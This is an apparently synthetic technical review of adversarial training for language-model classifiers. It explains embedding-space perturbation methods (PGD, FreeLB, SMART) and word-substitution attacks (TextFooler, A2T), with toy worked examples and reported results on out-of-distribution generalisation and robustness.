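# Embedding-space and input-space adversarial perturbations and out-of-distribution generalisation in language models

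## Tokens, embeddings and three meanings of generalisation

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on examples deliberately altered to make it fail. It began in image recognition, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can turn a model's correct answer into a confident wrong one. With language models, from small sentiment classifiers to chatbots, researchers can alter either the text or the model's internal representation of it. An input-space perturbation changes the text by swapping a word for a synonym, inserting a phrase or paraphrasing a sentence. An embedding-space perturbation leaves the text unchanged and adds a small vector to the numbers that represent each piece of it inside the model. Gradients make these vectors easy to find, but the altered numbers usually don't correspond to any text that a person could type. Researchers therefore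 want to know whether training on them improves a model's performance on ordinary text, on text from an unfamiliar source (out-of-distribution, or OOD, data), or on text that an attacker has rewritten.

### From a review to a prediction

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of only five tokens: *a*, *bad*, *decent*, *film* and *good*. The review "a good film" contains three tokens. Each becomes a one-hot vector, a column whose length is the vocabulary size, with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. *Good* is fifth in the vocabulary, so its column is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The three columns side by side form a matrix $Z$.

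The model also holds a matrix $V$ with one column of learned numbers per token. That column is the token embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries; here two will do:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.8&0.7&0.0&0.9\\0.0&0.6&0.4&0.9&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $V$ by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so the product $X = VZ$ is just a lookup:

$$X=VZ=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9&0.0\\0.0&0.5&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

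The rest of the computation is ordinary arithmetic on $X$. A real model passes $X$ through many layers, but the toy model just adds up the first row, multiplies the sum by 3 to get 3.0, and uses the logistic function to turn that into a 95.3% probability that the review is positive. If positive is the right label, the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is 0.049.

The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each number in $X$ to increase the loss. Here, lowering any number in the first row increases it. Lowering the 0.9 of *good* to 0.8 reduces the probability to 93.7% and raises the loss to 0.065. A smaller change would have had a smaller effect, and this smoothness makes the gradient useful. However, no token has the embedding (0.8, 0.5). The closest is *good*, at (0.9, 0.5), followed by *decent*, at (0.7, 0.4).

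Text has no such small steps. We can compute a gradient for $Z$ too, but a small step along it produces a column like (0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.9), which is one-tenth *decent* and nine-tenths *good* and matches no actual word. A real edit has to replace the whole word. Replacing *good* with *decent* takes the probability to 91.7%. Replacing it with *bad* takes it to 10.9%, but this also changes the correct label, so the model has made no mistake. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) met this obstacle when they adapted adversarial training from images to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, and they avoided it by perturbing the embeddings.

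### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast adversarial training as a contest between a minimum and a maximum. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, a training method for language models, write the version for embeddings as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(Z,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

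In this formula, $X$ holds the embeddings of one text and $\delta$ is the perturbation, a matrix of the same shape. The model is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its learnable parameters, including the embedding matrix $V$. The correct label is $y$ and the loss is $L$. The inner maximum is the largest loss that can result from any $\delta$ whose norm, or overall length, is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. Zhu and colleagues compute the norm as the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the perturbation to *good* above has norm 0.1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of this worst-case loss over texts and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum selects the parameters that make this average as small as possible. If $\delta$ is fixed at zero, the inner maximum drops out and the formula describes ordinary training.

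Input-space training replaces the perturbation ball with a set of allowed rewritings and takes the maximum over those. Mądry and colleagues deliberately leave the set of allowed changes open, because that choice determines what success would mean. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no allowed attack could fool the model. The formula does not cover changes outside the set or texts from any source other than $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so in practice the model trains against an approximate worst case.

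### Three things called generalisation

Papers on this subject use "generalisation" for at least three measurements.

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. For a classifier trained on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB), it is the accuracy on other IMDB reviews.

*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) defines OOD accuracy as the share of correct answers on the same task when the test examples come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_e$ that the model did not see in training. For sentiment, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) trains on film reviews and tests on 4,750 social media posts, which differ in topic, style and length. The test leaves out neutral posts, so "positive" and "negative" still mean what they meant in training.

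An OOD score describes performance under one particular shift, and shifts vary a lot in size. In experiments for *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, was trained to predict star ratings from one category of Amazon reviews. Its performance held up when the training and test reviews came from different clothing categories (men's, women's and baby), but fell when it was trained on baby clothing and tested on music. The same experiments found a noticeable drop between two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes IMDB as long reviews by lay people and SST-2 as texts by experts.

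The third measurement, robustness to attack, uses the original test reviews after an attacker has rewritten them. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that finds the words that most affect a prediction and swaps them for near-synonyms until the prediction flips. One review in the paper's tests read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which reversed the classifier's prediction. On IMDB reviews, the program cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words on average. That is an attack success rate of about 85%, counting only the reviews that BERT had classified correctly before the attack.

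Such figures probably overstate the weakness. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed failed to preserve the meaning. In the TextFooler study, by contrast, human judges gave the original and altered sentences from short film reviews the same label 92% of the time. The first study assessed individual substitutions and the second assessed whole sentences, and a clumsy synonym can leave a review's overall sentiment intact. Still, part of any attack success rate reflects poorly altered text, so comparisons between models under the same attack are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

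Robustness should count as generalisation only when training did not use the attack being tested. Mądry and colleagues trained image networks against a one-step gradient attack with a large radius, and the networks adapted to that attack's narrow range of outputs. They showed no robustness against PGD, which takes many gradient steps. Similarly, when a language model is trained only on perturbed embeddings, any text attack is one that training did not use.

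Li and colleagues treat attacked text as a kind of OOD data, whereas the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists adversarial attacks and OOD generalisation as separate capabilities. Separating them is useful in practice because an attacker uses the model to choose each alteration, while a restaurant review on Yelp is the same whichever model classifies it. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) reports all three quantities for the same sentiment classifiers, using IMDB, Yelp and four word-substitution attacks.

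### Why one success does not imply another

The three measurements average over different inputs, and a model can rely on patterns that hold for one set of inputs but fail for another. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case where accuracy and robustness provably conflict. Each example has one feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many features whose averages are shifted slightly towards the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by twice that shift reverses the weak features' correlation with the label, and the classifier's accuracy drops below 1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% with or without the attacker. In this construction, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy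 under attack. The distribution is artificial, so the theorem shows that the conflict can exist, but not how large it is in film reviews.

Gokhale and colleagues found that OOD accuracy and robustness can move in opposite directions on real text. They tested natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took a model with ordinary training and retrained it on a filtered set that left out the 90% of examples that were easiest for simple classifiers. Average OOD accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.8%, but in-distribution accuracy fell from 89.6% to 62.6%, and robustness, measured as accuracy on automatically altered test sentences, fell from 79.7% to 64.3%. Most of the OOD gain came from two parts of a single test set, HANS, which uses sentence pairs with many shared words to catch models that treat word overlap as a sign that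 one sentence follows from the other. On question answering, the same filter lowered all three figures. On handwritten digits, where the team varied the amount of training data, OOD accuracy and robustness rose together. Whether the two move together therefore depends on the task and the intervention.

There is less evidence on larger generative models. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) applied two prompting strategies, one designed against attacks and one for OOD inputs, and correlated the scores. They found no clear correlation for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a negative one for the 13-billion version and a positive one for Mixtral. Each correlation rests on only three conditions and four benchmarks. The team also had to assume that its product reviews and medical cases were OOD for these models,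 which is questionable for models trained on much of the internet. The sign of any one correlation is therefore weak evidence, but the results don't support the idea that one kind of robustness leads to the other.

### The contrast with vision

Early results suggested that adversarial training might improve a model's accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on a mixture of clean and perturbed images of handwritten digits, and its error on clean test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

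With stronger attacks and harder images, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Tsipras and colleagues varied the amount of training data. With few examples, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most visibly on digits. With the full datasets it lowered clean accuracy, and the drop grew with the strength of the attack. By the end of the decade, computer-vision researchers widely accepted that making a network more robust reduced its accuracy.

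In text classification, by contrast, adversarial training had already reduced test error. Miyato and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes words one after another, and perturbed its embeddings with a single gradient step of fixed length. They first rescaled the embeddings, because the model could otherwise have made them so large that the perturbation was negligible. The error rate on the 25,000 IMDB test reviews fell from 7.39% to 6.21%, or about 295 fewer mistakes. Random noise reduced it only to 7.20%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. Error also fell on product reviews, news topics and Wikipedia categories, and it fell from 17.9% to 16.8% on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes.

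A variant called virtual adversarial training penalises any change that the perturbation causes in the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct, so it can also train on unlabelled reviews. On IMDB it lowered the error further, to 5.91%. On Rotten Tomatoes, which has few labelled examples, it raised the error to 19.1% when used alone. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the unlabelled data had outweighed the labelled data, so that training made the model's predictions stable at the expense of accuracy.

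Adversarial training changed the embeddings themselves. In the baseline model, *bad* was the third-nearest neighbour of *good*, presumably because the two words can fill the same grammatical positions, but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth-nearest.

All these gains are in-distribution. Miyato and colleagues ran no text attacks and offered the method only as regularisation, a way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They did not present it as a defence because, they reasoned, a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Zhu and colleagues later extended the accuracy gains to large pretrained models, and *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) reported improvements in both generalisation and robustness. It measured robustness as accuracy on fixed collections of hard examples, such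 as a set that human annotators had written to exploit the weaknesses of earlier models, rather than by running new attacks on the model being tested. Researchers have since taken up embedding-space adversarial training as a defence for generative models, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound, for a simplified model, that links a larger perturbation radius in embedding space to lower risk from altered inputs.

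## How the two kinds of perturbation are computed

Adversarial training has to approximate the inner maximum in the training objective by finding an allowed change that raises the loss as much as possible. For embeddings, the gradient gives the direction of such a change, and a few passes through the model are enough. Perturbing text requires a search over actual words, and most of the design effort goes into trying fewer of them.

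### A gradient step on the embeddings

PGD holds the model's parameters fixed and searches the perturbation ball for a harmful $\delta$. It usually starts from a random point in the ball. A forward pass gives the loss at that point, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, with one number for each entry of $X$. Dividing the gradient by its norm keeps only its direction, so the step size $\alpha$ alone sets how far $\delta$ moves. If the step ends outside the ball, a projection moves $\delta$ to the nearest point on the surface. Zhu and colleagues write this as

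$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

where $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient and $\Pi$ is the projection.

Suppose a text has a single token whose embedding has two numbers, and the perturbation $\delta$ starts at zero. The gradient is (3, 4), the step size is 0.1 and the radius is 0.08. The gradient's norm is 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the step moves $\delta$ to (0.06, 0.08). That point is 0.1 from the origin, which exceeds the radius, so we multiply it by 0.08/0.1 to get (0.048, 0.064), which is exactly 0.08 from the origin. If the loss were linear in $\delta$, it would have risen by 3 × 0.048 + 4 × 0.064 = 0.4, the largest increase possible for a perturbation of that length.

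Further steps are taken because real loss functions are curved. If the gradient at the new point is (4, 3), the next step leads to (0.128, 0.124), and the projection returns it to about (0.057, 0.056). The perturbation has not grown, but it has moved along the surface towards a higher loss.

After the last step, training holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the parameters by gradient descent to lower the loss at $X+\delta$. Miyato and colleagues ignore how $\delta$ depends on the parameters in this update. The next batch of texts gets new perturbations, computed for the updated model.

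The radius in this formula limits the norm of the whole matrix, so it applies to all the tokens in a text together. If 100 tokens move equally far, a radius of 0.08 lets each move 0.008. In practice, the tokens to which the loss is most sensitive move furthest. Some methods limit the largest single entry instead. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) do this in *Small Data, Big Noise* when they fine-tune a small fraction of a model's parameters on limited data. With a gradient of (3, 4) and a limit of 0.08 per entry, the best step under a straight-line approximation of the loss is (0.08, 0.08), because each entry can change by the full 0.08 regardless of the other. FreeLB++, a later variant of the method described next, removes the limit altogether.

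All these methods assume that the original label stays correct everywhere in the ball. This is plausible for a small radius, but nobody can check it by reading the perturbed example, because the example isn't text.

### FreeLB

A $K$-step PGD search needs $K$ forward and backward passes, whereas an ordinary training update needs one of each. Each backward pass could also supply the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation, but PGD discards it. FreeAT, an earlier method for images, used these gradients to update the parameters after every ascent step. The drawback is that each perturbation was then computed for parameters that had since changed.

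FreeLB, short for "Free Large-Batch", keeps the parameters fixed during the $K$ ascent steps, averages the gradients it collects along the way and updates once:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\tau}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the learning rate. The update is the same as for a batch $K$ times as large that contains $K$ differently perturbed copies of each text but not the original text.

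FreeLB draws each entry of the starting point $\delta_0$ uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ and divides by the square root of the number of entries, which puts $\delta_0$ inside the ball, typically about 58% of the way to the surface. The sum stops at $\delta_{K-1}$, so FreeLB never trains on the last perturbation it computes. For the four largest tasks in their main experiments, Zhu and colleagues used $K=2$, so half of the training signal came from a random perturbation and half from a point one gradient step away. This is milder than "multi-step adversarial training" suggests, and it is one reason to ask how much random embedding noise would achieve alone.

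Dropout complicates the procedure. During fine-tuning, models such as RoBERTa (a 2019 successor to BERT) randomly switch off some of their internal units on every forward pass to reduce overfitting. If the random selection, or mask, changed at each ascent step, each update to $\delta$ would be based on the loss of a slightly different network. FreeLB therefore draws one mask per batch and reuses it for all $K$ steps. On RTE, a small natural language inference dataset, RoBERTa-large had a median score over five runs of 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.1% with FreeLB and fresh masks, and 88.1% with FreeLB and a reused mask. On CoLA, a test of recognising grammatical sentences, the corresponding medians were 67.6, 69.3 and 71.1. The CoLA result is the firmer evidence for reusing the mask, because on RTE the standard deviation between runs was larger than the one-point gain from doing so.

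On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The BERT result is for single models, while the RoBERTa result combines seven models per task. BERT's accuracy on RTE rose from 66.4% to 70.1%, but its score on MRPC, which tests paraphrase recognition, fell slightly. On the development data, FreeLB beat plain PGD with the same step size and number of steps by 1.4 points on CoLA but only 0.1 on MNLI, the largest inference dataset.

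These results are from September 2019, on models that are now old and small, and they are mostly in-distribution. The main exception is the part of MNLI that uses genres absent from the training data, where BERT's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 84.6%, about as much as on the genres it was trained on.

FreeLB is still in use. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses it as a baseline with three steps and radii from 0.15 to 0.6, close to the 2019 settings. But the compute it needs remains a deterrent. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on separating formal logic from content, reports the same score of 57.53 for a configuration with FreeLB and for one with a penalty on inconsistent predictions, which takes less compute. The team kept the penalty when it moved to a larger model.

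### Penalising changes in the prediction

FreeLB uses the correct label to decide which perturbations are harmful. Virtual adversarial training instead adds a smoothness penalty on changes in the model's own prediction:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(f_\theta(X),\,f_\theta(X+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean text. $D$ measures the difference between two predictions, and $\lambda$ weights that difference. $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for predicted probabilities $p$ and $q$ is the sum of $p\log(p/q)$ over the possible labels.

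In the earlier toy model, the small change to *good* reduced the probability of a positive review from 95.3% to 93.7%. The KL divergence between those predictions is about 0.0022, and it would be the same if someone had mislabelled the review as negative. With that label, training on the labelled loss would look for perturbations that made the model even more confident that the review was positive, while the smoothness penalty counts a shift in either direction.

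Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced this approach in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* and called the quantity it rewards "local distributional smoothness" (LDS). Unlike PGD on the labelled loss, a gradient search here can't start at $\delta=0$, because the two predictions are identical there, so $D$ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. They instead take a tiny random vector, compute the gradient at that point and rescale the result to length $\epsilon$. Repeating this brings the vector closer to the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, but one repetition was enough in their experiments. The whole calculation took at most three forward and backward passes, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) reduced to two in *Virtual Adversarial Training*.

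A model that gave every review the same probability would incur no smoothness penalty but would be useless, so the clean loss has to stay in the objective. Altinisik and colleagues show how the penalty flattens a model's predictions, using a regression line $y=\theta x$ with a fixed perturbation $\delta$. The penalty changes the best slope from $\sum xy/\sum x^2$ to $\sum xy/\sum(x^2+\delta^2)$, so a larger perturbation gives a flatter line.

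*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) extended the penalty to fine-tuning pretrained language models. It uses a symmetrised KL divergence, which adds the divergences in both directions, and a single ascent step. Each entry may change by at most 0.00001. The step size is a hundred times that limit, so after projection any entry whose gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest ends up at plus or minus the limit. A separate penalty keeps predictions close to those of a running average of the model's earlier versions.

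With both penalties, BERT-base improved from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE. Jiang and colleagues then removed one penalty at a time. Without the smoothness penalty, MNLI accuracy fell to 84.8%, which suggests that the perturbations accounted for most of the gain. RTE accuracy fell only to 70.8%, and removing the other penalty did not change it. Either penalty alone produced nearly all of the gain on that small dataset, so the large RTE improvement is weak evidence for perturbing embeddings in particular.

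Altinisik and colleagues reduced this family to two representatives, which they named PGD-AT and LDS, when they compared training methods on sentiment data. Both start from Gaussian noise, take three gradient steps and keep the clean loss. They differ only in whether they compare the perturbed prediction with the label (PGD-AT) or the clean prediction (LDS). Single-step versions are also common. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, take one projected step from a random start and add the perturbed loss to the clean loss.

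| Method | Start | Limit on the perturbation | Steps | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Miyato and colleagues | zero | whole-text norm, 5.0 worked well | 1 | clean loss + perturbed loss |
| FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues | uniform noise | whole-text norm, 0.01 to 0.6 | 2 or 3 | average of perturbed losses |
| SMART, Jiang and colleagues | Gaussian noise | each entry, 0.00001 | 1 | clean loss + change in prediction + drift from earlier versions |
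| PGD-AT, Altinisik and colleagues | Gaussian noise | norm, 0.003 | 3 | clean loss + perturbed loss |
| LDS, Altinisik and colleagues | Gaussian noise | norm, 0.003 | 3 | clean loss + change in prediction |

The radii in the table are not directly comparable because the papers scale embeddings and measure perturbations differently. Miyato and colleagues rescaled their embeddings so that each coordinate had a variance of about 1. At that scale, an average IMDB review has a norm of roughly 250, so a radius of 5.0 is about 2% of it. FreeLB does not rescale its embeddings. SMART limits each entry of the perturbation separately. If every entry in a 512-token text moved by the full amount, the whole-text norm for BERT-base would be only about 0.006, less than a twentieth of the radii FreeLB used on most GLUE tasks.

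### Searching through actual words

An attacker can swap words, rewrite sentences or edit single characters. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes character edits such as adding a typo or an extra space. Adversarial training of classifiers usually uses word substitution.

A text with $m$ words, each with $n$ possible substitutes, has $(n+1)^m$ versions, counting the original. Ten words with 20 substitutes each give $21^{10}$ versions, or about 17 trillion. Running the model on all of them is infeasible, so attacks work through the text one word at a time and keep the best substitute found for each. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces such an attack, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), designed to need little enough computation for use during training.

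A2T first ranks the words in the text by importance. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every token embedding and sums the absolute values for each word, which takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the text's length. TextFooler instead deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence falls, which takes one forward pass per word. Switching TextFooler to the gradient-based ranking halved its running time.

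Ranking words by gradient measures how much a small change to each word would matter, while ranking by deletion measures how much each word contributes now. In the toy model, deleting *good* from "a good film" lowers the probability of a positive review from 95.3% to 57.4%, while deleting *film* has no effect. Ranking by deletion therefore puts *good* first. The model adds up the words' first coordinates, so the gradient is the same for all three words and ranking by gradient produces a tie. Yoo and Qi nevertheless cite an earlier benchmark in which gradient ranking was the fastest search method and had a competitive success rate.

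For each word, A2T then collects 20 candidate substitutes from a fixed set of word vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. These vectors are separate from the model's own token embeddings. A variant called A2T-MLM instead uses a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context. The synonym vectors are the same in every context, so the substitutes can make sentences clumsy. The masked model produces fluent sentences but can change their meaning, since *good*, *bad* and *short* all fit into "a ___ film".

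Filters then remove unsuitable candidates. A substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word. The new text must score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to compare sentences. At most 10% of the words may change. A2T also requires a similarity of at least 0.8 between the old and new words' vectors. A2T-MLM has no such test, although a part-of-speech check allows swaps such as *bad* for *good*.

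The 10% limit matters most for short texts. In a ten-word sentence, only one word may change, so the number of possible versions falls from 17 trillion to at most 200. In a review of 239 words, the IMDB average, 23 words may change, so an exhaustive search is still impossible.

A2T therefore goes down the importance ranking. At each word, it runs the model on the candidates that passed the filters and keeps the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label. It stops as soon as the prediction flips. During training it also stops after 200 queries to the model, which is enough for ten words if all 20 candidates for each word pass the filters.

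Training starts with one ordinary pass through the data, followed by three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial pass, A2T attacks texts in random order until its successful examples equal 20% of the training set. Yoo and Qi train on 20,000 IMDB reviews, so each adversarial pass adds 4,000 altered ones. The altered reviews keep their original labels, and the losses on the original and altered reviews have equal weight. In a test on IMDB, 20% produced a more robust model than the other shares tried, including larger ones.

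A2T also differs from embedding-space training in when it computes perturbations and which ones it keeps. PGD and FreeLB compute perturbations for every batch, using the current model. A2T generates its examples before each pass through the training data, because its attack needs additional neural networks that would take up memory needed for training. Later batches therefore use examples generated against an older version of the model. A2T also discards attacks that fail to change the model's prediction, whereas PGD trains on the perturbation it finds even if the model still classifies the perturbed input correctly.

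Gradients can help choose substitutes as well as rank words. HotFlip, a method that Tamber and colleagues adapt for training, estimates how a swap affects the loss by multiplying the gradient at a token by the difference between the new and old embeddings. In the toy model, replacing *good* with *decent* has an estimated loss increase of 0.028 and a true increase of 0.038. Replacing it with *bad* has an estimated increase of 0.24 and a true increase of 2.17. The estimates rank the two swaps correctly, but the estimate for *bad* is far too low because the gradient describes the loss only near the original embedding. HotFlip-style attacks therefore use the estimates to shortlist swaps and then run the model on the shortlisted ones.

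The same approach extends to other edits. Cohen and colleagues list possible typing errors in a text and use gradients to select the most harmful ones. For text-generation tasks, they have a language model write the variants.

### Augmentation without an adversary

Training on altered text is adversarial only if the method selects alterations for their high loss. Back-translation and SSMBA, two common methods of data augmentation, do not. Back-translation uses a translation program to translate a text into another language and back, which usually produces a paraphrase. Yoo and Qi translate from English to German and back. SSMBA hides some of the words and fills the gaps with a masked language model. A2T-MLM also uses a masked language model to generate candidate words, but unlike SSMBA, it uses the classifier to choose among them, keeping the word that most damages the classifier's prediction.

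These alterations don't depend on the model being trained, so a program can produce them all before training starts. They are also useful controls. If back-translated reviews improve a classifier as much as A2T's do, the benefit may come from more varied text, and the search for harmful words may have added little. Tamber and colleagues' paraphrase training is similar. A language model rewrites each text, and training penalises any difference between the scores of the two versions, without searching for the paraphrase that would cause the largest difference.

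## Which text attacks an embedding perturbation covers

Researchers who train on perturbed embeddings often hope that the model will also resist altered text. An embedding-space adversary is strictly stronger than a text-based one only if it can also do everything the text-based one can, so its perturbation ball must contain every altered text the attacker might use. Zhu and colleagues give a reason to expect resistance to altered text, calling their embedding-space adversary "strictly stronger" because it can change word embeddings in ways that no edit to the text can. Almost every point in the ball does match no token, but this doesn't show that the ball contains all the altered texts.

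A small worst-case loss over the perturbation ball guarantees a small loss only on rewritings inside the ball. Training may still help with rewritings outside it, but finding out whether it does requires an experiment.

### A ball, two synonyms and an opposite

Suppose that each embedding has two numbers and that the text is a single word at (0, 0). Its two synonyms are at (1, 0) and (0, 1.2), and a word of opposite meaning is at (0.8, 0.6). The synonyms are 1 and 1.2 away from the original word, and the opposite is 1 away.

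A ball of radius 0.1 contains infinitely many points, but the original is the only word among them. Training on this ball makes the model's predictions stable very close to the original but does not constrain them at either synonym. A ball of radius 1.2 includes both synonyms, but it also includes the opposite, so training pushes the model to give the opposite the original's label. Any ball large enough to include the nearer synonym has this problem, because the opposite is exactly as close to the original as that synonym is.

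In the embeddings of Miyato and colleagues' baseline model, *bad* was so close to *good* that a ball around *good* large enough to contain many of its synonyms would probably have contained *bad* as well.

A triangle with corners at the original and its two synonyms works better because it excludes the opposite. It contains the points where $x$ and $y$ are not negative and $x + y/1.2$ is at most 1, and for the opposite that sum is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The smallest rectangle that has sides parallel to the axes and holds the original and both synonyms also holds the opposite.

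| Region | Synonym at (1, 0) | Synonym at (0, 1.2) | Opposite at (0.8, 0.6) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, radius 0.1 | outside | outside | outside | 0.03 |
| Ball, radius 1 | inside | outside | inside | 3.14 |
| Ball, radius 1.2 | inside | inside | inside | 4.52 |
| Rectangle | inside | inside | inside | 1.20 |
| Triangle | inside | inside | outside | 0.60 |

### Several swaps share one radius

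Attackers usually change more than one word, and FreeLB's radius applies to the whole text. Each swap changes one column of the embedding matrix. If $k$ swaps each move their column by a distance $d$, the norm of the combined perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|=\sqrt{d^2+\dots+d^2}=d\sqrt{k}$$

Covering $k$ word swaps, each at distance 1, takes a radius of $\sqrt{k}$, so four swaps need a radius of 2 and nine need a radius of 3. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks on BERT succeeded on more than 89% of IMDB reviews, with 4.5 words changed on average. For this realistic value of $k$, the radius would have to be about 2.1 times the distance of a typical swap.

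On most GLUE tasks, FreeLB's radius was between 0.15 and 0.6. A ball of that size contains an attack that swaps 4.5 words only if the typical swap moves an embedding by at most 0.07 at the smallest radius or 0.28 at the largest. Zhu and colleagues report no distances between neighbouring tokens in BERT or RoBERTa, so their radii don't show whether real swaps are that short.

We can still compare the radius with the size of the embeddings themselves. Suppose that all $n$ token embeddings in a text have the same length $r$, so that the text's norm is $r\sqrt{n}$. Suppose also that each substitute has cosine similarity $c$ to the word it replaces, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Each swap then covers a distance of $r\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, and as a share of the text's norm, $k$ swaps need a radius of

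$$\frac{\epsilon}{\|X\|}=\sqrt{2\,\frac{k}{n}\,(1-c)}$$

The formula gives a radius of 20% of the text's norm at the A2T attack's limits of 10% of the words and a similarity of 0.8. The radius that worked well for Miyato and colleagues was about 2% of an average IMDB review's norm. At a similarity of 0.8, a radius that size is enough to swap one word in 1,000, which is far less than one word per review. To check how reliably PGD finds the worst perturbation, Zhu and colleagues used a radius of 1% of the text's norm, which is enough to swap one word in 4,000.

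These figures are rough because real embeddings differ in length. A2T also measures similarity with separate synonym vectors, and a classifier's own embeddings may place the same pairs further apart. But the gap is about tenfold, so modest errors in the assumptions wouldn't close it. At the radii that improved ordinary accuracy, the ball probably contains very few of the texts that a word-substitution attack produces.

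### Removing the norm limit

The obvious response is to make the ball bigger. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) does this with FreeLB++, which is FreeLB without the projection step. After $t$ steps of length $\alpha$ from zero, the perturbation's norm is at most $t\alpha$, so the number of steps limits its size instead of the radius.

A comparison of FreeLB++ with ten other defences for BERT used IMDB reviews and AG News, a set of short news items in four categories. Attackers could use up to 50 substitutes per word and change up to 10% of the words in a review or 30% in a news item. After a TextFooler attack, plain BERT classified 10.3% of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 29.4% for FreeLB and 45.3% for FreeLB++. On AG News, the figures were 19.1%, 31.6% and 51.5%. FreeLB++ also raised accuracy on unaltered text by about a percentage point on IMDB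 and half a point on AG News.

A separate test varied the radius. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered news items and after two attacks. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from a masked language model, while TextFooler uses a fixed set of synonym vectors.

| Radius | PGD, unaltered | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, unaltered | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
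| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
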